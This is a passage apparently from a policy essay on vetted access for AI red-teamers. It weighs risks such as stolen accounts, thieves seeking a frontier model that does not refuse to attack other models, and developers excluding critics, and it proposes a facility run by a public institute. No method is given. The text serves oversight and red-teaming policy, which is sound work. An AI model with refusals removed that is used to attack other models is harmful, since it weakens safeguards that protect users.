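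Vetting also has weaknesses. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and use beyond the approved purpose among the risks of trusted access, and thieves would be tempted to steal access to a frontier model that does not refuse to attack other models. A developer that chooses its own testers could also exclude its critics, or make future access depend on favourable results. A facility run by a public institute would reduce that conflict of interest, but only if developers agreed to supply it with recent models with refusals removed.
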